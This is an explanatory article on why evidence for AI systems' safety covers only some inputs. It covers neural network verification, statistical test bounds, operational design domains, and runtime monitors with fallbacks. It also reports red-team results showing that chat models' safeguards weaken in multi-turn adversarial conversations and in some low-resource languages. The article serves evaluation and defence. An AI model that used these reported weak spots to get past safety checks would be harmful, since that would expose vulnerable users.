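# AI guarantees that hold for only some inputs, and how systems should act on the rest

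## What it means for assurance to be uneven

An AI system takes an input, such as a photograph, a question, or the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and produces an output, such as a label, a reply, or an instruction to turn left. People who rely on the system need a reason to think its outputs will be acceptable, and that reason is almost never equally good for every input. Engineers may have a mathematical proof for a few kinds of input, thousands of test results for others, and no evidence for the rest.

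Engineers call such reasons assurance. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the word as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about a system's security or privacy, and the same idea applies to claims about safety or accuracy. Each claim concerns some set of inputs. A *region* is a set of possible inputs that share stated properties, such as every message in Portuguese, or every encounter between two aircraft below a given speed. An *assured region* is one covered by a stated guarantee or adequate evidence. A *weakly assured region* contains inputs that may well occur in use but for which the evidence is thin or absent. The term describes only the evidence, so a system may still perform well in a weakly assured region.

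### Proofs, statistical bounds and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, so it is possible to prove theorems about it. These theorems usually have the form "for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) has the property ψ", where ψ might be "the label stays the same" or "the advice is not to turn towards the other aircraft". A proof establishes the property for every input in the region at once, whereas a test, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out, checks only one input.

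Most proof software works by computing limits on what the output can be. A toy case from the same paper shows how this works and why it can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds them. The result is 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. The fastest method bounds y₁ and y₂ separately. Each lies between −2 and 2, so the method concludes only that their sum lies between −4 and 4. If the safety requirement is that the output stay below 3, the requirement holds, but this method cannot confirm it and returns "unknown". More careful methods track how the quantities depend on one another, or split the input region into pieces and handle each separately. They settle more cases but take far more computing time.

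A proof applies to one property, one region and one network, and it depends on the software that produced it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list incorrect or unsupported results for eight of the thirteen competing tools, though the winner had only one. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers. These uncertainties are small compared with those of other kinds of evidence, but they still limit what a proof guarantees.

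A statistical bound comes from random sampling. Suppose an assessor draws 3,000 inputs independently from the traffic the system will meet, and the system makes no errors on them. If the true error rate were 0.1% or more, the probability of seeing no errors would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The method doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works on models of any size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes such bounds for AI regulation, lists this as a main advantage and lists as the main drawback that the bound depends on how the inputs were sampled. The bound applies to the average error rate over one mix of inputs. It allows some errors, does not show which inputs they occur on, and no longer applies if the mix changes.

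Testing, in the looser sense, means choosing inputs by any method that seems sensible (a benchmark, a simulator, an expert trying to break the system) and looking at the outputs. Each result is conclusive about the input tested, but a pass strictly proves nothing about any other input. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records researchers' discussions at a US National Science Foundation meeting, the field still lacks adequate measures of when a set of tests is good enough. But a tester can target the cases most likely to cause trouble, which random sampling cannot do. Tests also work for properties that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as "this reply would not mislead a patient".

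*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues against merging proofs, statistics, simulations and field data into a single confidence score, because they differ in strength and rest on different assumptions. That seems right, since averaging a proof about a tiny region with a pass rate from a simulator gives a number with no clear meaning for any input.

### Why some regions have so little evidence

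Part of the reason is the training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys what happens to rare material in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In text from the web, a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Each fact changes the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears during training, so rare facts have a weak effect that later training can overwrite. The survey describes weak performance on languages with little written material online. It also cites a study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of observed rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Figures like these will be different for newer models, but the mechanism does not depend on any one model.

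Proofs cover only some inputs for a different reason, which is computing time. Checking properties of the most common type of network is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, so a proof can cover a sizeable part of all possible encounters. Image networks have thousands of inputs, and a proof typically covers only tiny changes to a single photograph. In one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, no pixel may change by more than 1/255 of its range. In another, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

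Verification tools can run out of time even on these boxes. On six image classifiers trained in a way designed to make proofs possible, a leading tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. For one of the classifiers, it failed to finish 14% of the tasks in time. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while language models commonly have billions.

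Language models bring a further difficulty because a region of texts can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the region. They therefore restrict the claim to sets of texts with a structure that a proof can use. The networks in the competition's own language benchmark have only about 4,000 parameters, and they sort sentences into two classes after another model has turned each sentence into 30 numbers.

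Tests mostly cover ordinary situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human review reduced that to 0.03% of the total. At that rate, 3,000 miles picked at random would contain about one mile of the driving that matters most for safety. Testers can search for rare cases, as Waymo did, but someone has to describe what to look for.

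These causes reinforce one another. A situation that is rare in the world is usually also rare in the training data and the test set, so evidence is often scarcest where there is most reason to expect errors.

### Unproved, untested and unfamiliar inputs

An input is unproved if no proof applies to it, untested if nobody has checked the system's output on it, and unfamiliar if it is unlike the model's training data. None of these conditions implies either of the others, though people often treat them as one.

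Proof software can run out of time on a test photograph from the same collection as the training images. The researchers still know what label the network gives the photograph and whether that label is right, but they have no proof for the small box of inputs around it.

If a property of an ACAS Xu network has been proven for a range of distances, angles and speeds, the proof applies to every encounter between two aircraft in that range, even if no simulator has ever run that exact combination. It would apply even if the training data had contained nothing similar, since a proof uses only the network's weights.

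An input can be unfamiliar to a model and still have been tested. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary test photographs by increasing amounts, which made them unlike the training data, and measured a classifier's accuracy on them. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the images at the first step of brightening, and only 37.9% at the strongest.

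The same figures show that the classifier can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, since it failed on about 6% of the untouched photographs. Familiar inputs can also fall outside the conditions a system was designed for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They compared its training images with its operational design domain, the written set of conditions under which designers intend a system to work. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images fell inside that domain.

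### How a good average hides a bad region

Suppose a system errs on 0.2% of inputs in a strong region that receives 95% of the traffic, and on 20% of inputs in a weak region that receives the other 5%. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.19% + 1.00% ≈ 1.2%.

The weak region produces 84% of the errors behind this respectable-looking average, so removing every error from the strong region would only bring the overall error rate down to 1.0%. The average also depends on the traffic mix, which the developer does not control.

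| Share of traffic in the weak region | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% |

Only the mix of inputs changes from one row to the next; the model stays the same. The mix might shift because a hospital starts serving a different population, or because winter comes. An attacker can produce the mix in the last row by sending only inputs from the weak region. A different system that errs on 1.2% of inputs in both regions would start with the same headline score but stay at 1.2% in every row, so the headline score is not enough to distinguish the two systems.

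Real systems show such gaps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy between 0.61 and 0.92 across patient subgroups that its method found in the data. Part of that spread may reflect how common the condition was in each subgroup. Accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94 across subgroups defined by conventional recorded attributes, so an assessor who checked only those would have missed the subgroups with the lowest accuracy.

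*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on AI-simulated research participants, describes overall accuracy as a weighted average dominated by the largest groups and recommends reporting the worst group's result beside it. It also advises choosing the groups before validation, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. The clinical result suggests that this may not be enough on its own, because choosing groups in advance guards against picking out flukes but will not find a weak region that nobody suspected.

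### What surrounds the model

Since models will stay weak on some inputs, designers add safeguards around them. Face recognition on a phone is an everyday example. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's device as less than 1 in 1,000,000. The chance is higher for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Apple gives no figure for these groups.

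After five failed face matches, the phone requires the passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* lists other triggers, including a restart, a remote lock command and 48 hours without an unlock.

The counters and timers serve as a *monitor*, a component that judges during use whether the current input or state lies in the assured region. Declining to use a face to make the decision is *abstention*. Abstention comes in degrees in language models, and Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, count expressing uncertainty as a form of it, as well as a flat "I don't know". The passcode is the *fallback*, what the system does instead of its normal behaviour once the monitor fires. The *wrapper* is everything around the model: monitors, fallbacks, and any procedures or human review.

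None of the phone's rules detects a twin. The counter responds to failed matches, but a twin who gets in has matched successfully. For this case, Apple advises worried owners to use a passcode. The difficulty is general, because there is normally no correct answer to compare with during use, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

In the worked example, a perfect monitor that abstained on the whole weak region would keep the error rate among answered inputs at 0.2%, whatever the traffic. But it would refuse 5% of inputs at first and half of them after the shift, so the fallback would have to be good enough to handle that many.

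Someone who must deploy or judge a system works in a rough order. They first divide the inputs into regions and record the evidence for each. They then prove what they can, either for whole regions with a backup for the rest, or by computing a certificate (a proved statement about the model's output) for each input as it arrives. Where they can't get a proof, they set a threshold for abstention with a statistical bound on the remaining errors, and learn when that bound fails. Next, they detect unfamiliar inputs, choose a fallback for them and decide which cases should go to people. They then train the model itself to hold back, and finally test how the whole arrangement behaves outside the assured region.

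## Dividing the input space and recording the evidence for each part

A proof or statistical bound applies to a stated set of inputs, so an assessor has to divide up the inputs before collecting either. The assessor first names the properties of an input that could affect performance, such as rainfall or language, and divides each property into ranges or categories. Each combination of these forms a *cell*, a region that overlaps with no other. The assessor then estimates how often each cell will occur in use and records which proofs or tests exist for it, which version of the model they apply to, and their results. Where this evidence falls short of what the application needs, the assessor marks a gap.

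### Naming the conditions of use

For vehicles, much of this work goes into writing the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features (quoted in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*). ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a hierarchy for specifying the ODD, with scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (mainly other traffic) at the top.

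EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses nearly the same definition but applies it to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a larger system that contains the model. This is difficult because, as Dario and colleagues point out, limits that make sense for an aircraft do not always match the limits that matter for a network. A pilot can check altitude and weather, but a network that detects runways responds to image properties such as brightness and contrast.

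A list of ranges is also only part of an ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, so a speed and a turning radius that are each within range may be impossible together.

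The standards do not specify which conditions matter for a particular system. Hazards are a sensible place to start, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do for a self-parking car. They trace a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to the events that could cause it, and link each event to something measurable. They divide rain into three bands, with heavy rain starting at 0.77 cm per hour, and fog into five, the worst with visibility under 60 metres. Snow and speed have three bands each, ambient light has five, and the car's own lighting has two.

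These make 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 1,350 combinations. Many will hardly ever occur, such as heavy rain with heavy snow, but hundreds of plausible ones could easily remain, even before adding the type of road or the people nearby.

### When engineers cannot write the conditions down

Some conditions interact in ways that experts struggle to describe in advance, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, therefore derive the ODD from records of normal operation. Their method gives every recorded state a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

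α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

so a new state x scores highly if it lies close to one recorded state or moderately close to several. States above a threshold count as inside the ODD. Held-out records set the threshold, at a level that should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of future normal states, provided that those states come from the same source as the records.

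Christensen and colleagues tried this on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. Over 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% of all test states for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of normal states, the method accepted only 59% of the states inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of either domain. For a map of evidence, this kind of error is better than the reverse, since the missing states are ones for which there are no data.

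A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the recorded points. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD, the hull still accepted 54.7% of test points from the missing region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied examples from the region as points to exclude.

They caution that a derived ODD shows where data are dense, which is different from where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. The method therefore helps estimate which conditions the system will meet, but someone still has to find out how the system performs in them. The same score can also serve as a monitor during operation.

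### How many tests a cell needs

If n independent tests in a cell all pass, the 95% upper bound on the cell's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. This gives the earlier bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests. If exactly one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Dividing the inputs leaves far fewer tests to support a claim about each part. In an invented example, the parking system has passed 3,000 tests, drawn in proportion to expected use, and an assessor sorts them by light and weather.

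| Cell | Share of use | Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 80% | 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Rain, daylight | 12% | 360 | 0.83% |
| Dry, dark | 7% | 210 | 1.4% |
| Rain, dark | 1% | 30 | 9.5% |

The overall bound is still 0.1%, but these tests cannot rule out that the car fails nearly one time in ten on wet nights.

Running 750 of the 3,000 tests in each cell would bound every cell at 0.4%. The bound would be looser than before for dry daylight but more than twenty times tighter for wet nights. The average of the four bounds, weighted by use, would barely change, from 0.39% to 0.40%. Both averages exceed 0.1% because they combine the worst rates the tests allow in all four cells at once. Testing in proportion to use therefore seems a poor default where rare conditions are also the dangerous ones.

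With 50 cells, a bound of 0.1% on each takes 150,000 clean tests in total. Each bound still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so two or three of the 50 might be. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the assessor can require 99.9% confidence in each, which takes about 6,900 clean tests per cell, or 345,000 in total. At 95% confidence per cell, all 1,350 parking cells would need about 4 million clean tests.

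Few projects have the resources to do this on real roads. Assessors can merge cells that they have good reason to believe are similar, or accept looser bounds where a failure would do little harm. Where a formal proof is possible, it covers every input in a cell without sampling.

### Adding the cells up by expected use

Once tests no longer follow the pattern of use, the raw pass rate stops being an estimate of reliability in service. The remedy is to weight each cell:

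λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Here λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in that cell, and λ is the overall failure rate. If the pattern of use changes but the failure rate within each cell stays the same, the assessor can update the weights Opᵢ without repeating the tests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) then applied it to a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. In the challenge, a classifier sorts points in a 1 × 1 square into two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong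 and colleagues made each cell 0.004 wide, expecting each cell to hold only one class. This gave them 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

They estimated how often each cell occurs by placing a smooth bump on every recorded point and adding up the bumps. They estimated each cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random points in the cell and counting the wrong labels. If a cell contained both classes, they cautiously set its failure rate to 1. They then weighted each cell's failure rate by how often the cell occurs, added up the results, and accounted for the statistical uncertainty in both sets of estimates to get an upper bound on the overall failure rate.

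Dong and colleagues state the assumptions behind this approach. The recorded data must reflect real use, though they concede that it often doesn't, because developers usually collect similar numbers of training examples from each category. Inputs within a cell must be equally likely, and the errors in the various estimates must be independent.

The assumption about empty cells looks the most fragile. Nobody knows the correct label in a cell without data, so the method uses whichever label the classifier itself gives to most random points there. If the classifier were wrong throughout such a cell, the method would record a failure rate of zero. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. That may often be true, but the assumption makes the estimate most optimistic where there is the least evidence. Empty cells usually get small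 weights, which limits the effect of these errors as long as the pattern of use stays the same.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With cells of the same width, three inputs would give about 16 million cells and five would give nearly a trillion. For images, Dong and colleagues compress each picture into a short list of features, estimate how often each part of that smaller space occurs in use, and test only a random sample of cells. This works if the compression keeps whatever makes the network fail.

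### Language and conversation length

The natural dimensions for dividing a chatbot's inputs include language, topic, conversation length and the operator's instructions to the model. Some developers report safety tests along these dimensions in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported results by language for Claude Opus 4.6. On requests that broke its usage policy, the share of harmless responses ranged from 99.11% in English, the lowest of seven languages, to 99.87% in Arabic. The model also refused some acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, at rates of 0.37% in English, 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi. A record of harmful responses alone would not show that the model refused these acceptable requests about three times as often in Arabic as in English.

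Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 pools the same seven languages into one rate, 94.67% for the model without operator instructions. With equal numbers of prompts per language, six languages at 99% and one at 69% would give about that rate. The February results make such a gap unlikely, but a pooled rate cannot rule it out.

Outside those seven languages, there is less evidence, and it is less reassuring. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on machine-translated prompts. The model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts in five other languages and to none of 75 in English, which only bounds the English failure rate at 3.9%. The highest rate for any one group was 24%, for one set of Yoruba prompts, but this is six unsafe answers out of 25, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 45%.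 Another model labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked those six.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines how models internally process harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most model-language pairs, these prompts produced less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English. A model with a weak signal might still refuse, so this result is better evidence of where to test than of how often models fail.

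English is not always the strong region. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were weaker in English than in languages with little written material. An assessor therefore has to measure the differences between languages separately for each model.

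Anthropic's results vary more by conversation length than by language. The table gives the share of acceptable responses from Claude Fable 5.1, or of conversations that stayed acceptable throughout. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

| Topic and setting | Single message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, no operator instructions | 99.30% | 60% |
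| Self-harm, Anthropic's own chat product | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety, no operator instructions | 99.90% | 84% |
| Child safety, Anthropic's own chat product | 99.98% | 100% |

Anthropic had found much the same in June for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 99.67% on single messages about self-harm and 54% on conversations.

The score drops partly because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. This can't fully explain the drop, because if replies failed independently at the single-message rate, a self-harm conversation would need over 70 replies to bring the score down to 60%. The conversations are also harder than single messages, because another model plays the user with tactics written by experts. The evidence is limited too. The 60% has a margin of 14 percentage points either way, which is what about 50 independent conversations would give if the margin is a 95% interval.

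The map of the input space needs a separate dimension for the operator's instructions because they make such a difference. A company that builds on the bare model cannot rely on test results from Anthropic's chat product.

### How the map goes wrong

Cells that are too coarse hide failures, just as an overall average does. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of responses were harmless overall, but the model failed more than 25% of the time on illegal and controlled substances. Results differed very little across the seven languages, so an assessor who had divided the tests only by language would have missed this weakness.

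Choosing cells after looking at the results is also risky. If a system fails on exactly 5% of inputs in every cell, and each of 50 cells gets 30 tests, about 11 cells will show no failures by luck alone. There is also a better than even chance that at least one cell will show five or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 17%. A developer who then draws the boundary of the ODD around the cells with no failures has chosen them by luck, because the excluded cells are no worse. The 3/n bound does not hold for cells chosen because they showed no failures.

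Human categories may not match the differences that determine which inputs a network handles badly. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares literal translations of harmful prompts with versions rewritten for the local culture. Most assessors would put both versions in the same cell, and the two scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Yet their representations diverged as they passed through the models' layers. Tests on translated prompts may therefore provide little evidence about how the models respond to what local users would write, even though the map shows the cell as tested.

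### Searching for weak groups automatically

Software can look for weak groups that nobody thought to name. A common approach represents each test input as a list of numbers taken from inside a network, so that inputs the network treats alike lie close together. The software then looks for clusters with unusually many errors, and a person inspects each cluster to determine what its inputs share. Similar searches can find groups that conventional attributes miss, such as the hidden patient subgroups in the clinical system.

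Decision trees are an alternative when the conditions are already measurable. They split the data repeatedly on whichever condition best separates successes from failures. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance applied them to simulations of the parking system. Under one resulting rule, the car is outside its ODD when the sun angle is at most 0.19 and the vehicle lighting is above 60.48 lux, a combination few engineers would have listed. But the published rules conflict. A car doing 60 km/h in light rain can satisfy one rule for being inside the ODD and another for being outside it, so engineers need to check the rules before adopting them.

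Koyejo's method suits language models, which have too many combinations of prompt and language to test each one heavily. It uses a statistical model with four quantities for each response: how robust the AI model is in general, how hard the prompt is, how hard the language is, and an extra term for that prompt in that language. A large extra term points to a weak combination that the averages for the prompt and the language would both hide. Large extra terms clustered in prompts about theft and weapons and in languages with less written material. The statistical model ranked a randomly chosen unsafe response as riskier than a safe one 94% of the time, and 87.5% of the time in a language whose results Koyejo had left out. It therefore gives some indication of where to look for weaknesses in untested languages.

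Native speakers traced some of the most extreme terms to bad translations, so in those cases the search had found a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the model.

No search can find failures in inputs that nobody collected. A search also covers so many candidate groups that some will look bad by chance, so a suspected group needs fresh tests before it is added to the map. Testing can take the most work for rare conditions, because relevant examples make up only a tiny share of ordinary operation, as in Waymo's driving logs.

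## Proving safety region by region and installing a backup for the rest

A formal proof can show that a network is safe in a region of rare inputs that would otherwise need thousands of tests, but verifiers don't succeed on every region. Engineers who need a guarantee for a whole operating range can let the network act where they have proved it safe and use a fallback everywhere else. The fallback is something they trust for other reasons, such as an older certified system.

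### How a verifier reaches an answer

A neural network verifier checks whether every input in a region produces an output with a required property. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The verifier proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample (an input whose output breaks the property), or returns "unknown".

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof that none exists is much harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope their competition will eventually require tools to output the proof itself. For now, the competition discourages guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

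Verification is hard because of the network's non-linear steps. The most common is the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If z has the same sign throughout the box, the function is a straight line there and causes no difficulty. If z can have either sign, verifiers commonly replace the function with two straight lines, one above it and one below. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025), the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) when z lies between a negative l and a positive u. The lower line is αz, where α can be set to any value between 0 and 1.

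Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5). The output must stay below 0.6, and in fact it never exceeds 0.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives an upper limit of 1, which is too loose to prove the requirement. With the straight lines, the first term is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least α(x − 0.5). Setting α to 0.5 gives a limit of 0.75 for every x. This is still above 0.6, so a tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

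An exact method continues by splitting the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, both terms are zero, so the output is 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the first term is x, and setting α to 1 shows that the second is at least x − 0.5. The output is therefore at most 0.5, which completes the proof. This procedure, *branch and bound*, can in principle settle any question about a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can double with every split. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰, although most neurons keep the same sign within a small box.

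In the competition, a simple search found most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. On the main track's 3,373 problems, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which does split, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

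### Replacing a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu originally used a large table, computed in advance, instead of neural networks. Once a second, the aircraft looks up its situation in the table and picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table takes up about 4 GB. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), that is too much for current aircraft hardware, which has memory in the hundreds of megabytes. Networks trained to imitate the table need far less space, but they sometimes give different advice.

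Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid that uses the networks where their advice provably fits the table and keeps the original table for the rest. They cut the space of encounters into 304,000 boxes along the table's own grid lines, so that the corners of each box are table entries. Each box covers a small range of distances to the other aircraft, angles to it, and relative headings. A box passes if

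decisions of the network in the box ⊆ decisions of the table in the box.

In other words, every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box must be one that the table gives there.

The first pass used DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes bounds. It took about 15 minutes per network design but could return only "proved" or "unknown". The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then checked the unknown boxes, which took between 48 and 63 hours per design. The scores for different advisories are close together where the system orders a turn, so most of the unknown boxes were there, and proof took longest where the advice matters most.

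During flight, a check module determines whether the current encounter falls in a failed box. If it does, the system uses the original table entries; otherwise, it uses the network. The check module is a monitor in the sense used earlier, with the table as its fallback. Its task is unusually simple because the list of failed boxes is complete and exact, so it doesn't have to rely on indirect signs of a problem.

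The list is also short. Each box takes 24 bytes, enough for two opposite corners with three coordinates each. For an older network design, the failed boxes needed 974 kB, which implies about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. For the two new designs, the failed boxes needed about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. The 24 bytes leave no room for the advisories, so the table entries must take some extra space. Christensen and colleagues give 162 kB and 39 kB for the same two safety nets. By any of these figures, the fallback is tiny compared with the 4 GB table, and the networks take up nearly all the memory.

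A network can pass the test without always giving the same advice as the table. In 87% of boxes, the table has only one advisory, so a passing network must give that one. In the other 13%, the table's advice changes within the box, and the network may give any of the box's advisories at any point. It could therefore advise a turn slightly earlier or later than the table would.

The proof also covers only horizontal advice, with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues give a plausible argument, but no proof, that these speeds are usually the worst case. Letting the speeds vary would raise the number of boxes to 36.8 billion, about 121,000 times as many. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years, although many computers could share the work.

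The hybrid also inherits any mistakes in the table. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the specification because aviation authorities have recognised it as a standard, and that recognition is based on evidence outside the proof.

### Checking every grid point instead

Christensen and colleagues test the networks directly instead of using solvers. With simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, they run the networks on every grid point of the table and store the correct advice for each point where a network is wrong. Because the number of grid points is finite, testing them all amounts to a proof for those points.

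| System | Networks agree with table | Networks | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% of points | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% of points | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The vertical system has far more grid points, so its 2% of errors fill a large table of exceptions. A worse network would make this table larger, but the combined system would still be correct at every grid point. Developers can therefore choose the network for its size and speed, as long as they repeat the full check after every change.

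Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. At run time the system moves each encounter to the nearest one, whereas the original system interpolates between neighbouring points. The guarantee is therefore only that the advice matches the table at the nearest grid point. Unlike the boxes of Damour and colleagues, it does not cover the space between points. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their simplified version.

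Networks may not be necessary here. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the table without changing its answers. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes/no questions that stores identical branches only once, and a program can check a property of the whole chart directly. If the right behaviour already exists as a table and exact compression makes it small enough, using the diagram seems simpler than training a network and correcting its errors.

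Most networks have no such table, because nobody has written down the right action for every situation a robot might face. Engineers instead have to state particular safety properties and determine where each one holds.

### Searching for the safe boxes

A verifier rejects a whole box of inputs if it contains even one bad input, so the engineer can't tell whether the network fails in one small corner or in half the box. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore look for all the smaller boxes in which the property holds. Finding them exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Even for a small network with two inputs, an exact count took 234 minutes.

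The approximate method, ε-ProVe, runs the network on 3,500 random points from a box of inputs. If every point satisfies the property, the method records the box as safe. If every point violates it, the method records the box as unsafe. If the results are mixed, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, stopping when the boxes reach a minimum size ε. It does not record a box as safe if the results are still mixed at that size.

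If more than 0.5% of a box's volume were unsafe, the chance of all 3,500 points missing the unsafe part would be at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. This is small enough to give 99.9% confidence in about 40,000 boxes at once.

For the two-input network, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find safe boxes covering 78.5% of the space, compared with 79.1% in the exact count. For one ACAS Xu network and property, it took 27 seconds to find 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the region. An estimate from a million random points put the safe share of that region at 99.3%, so the boxes missed about 1.8% of the region.

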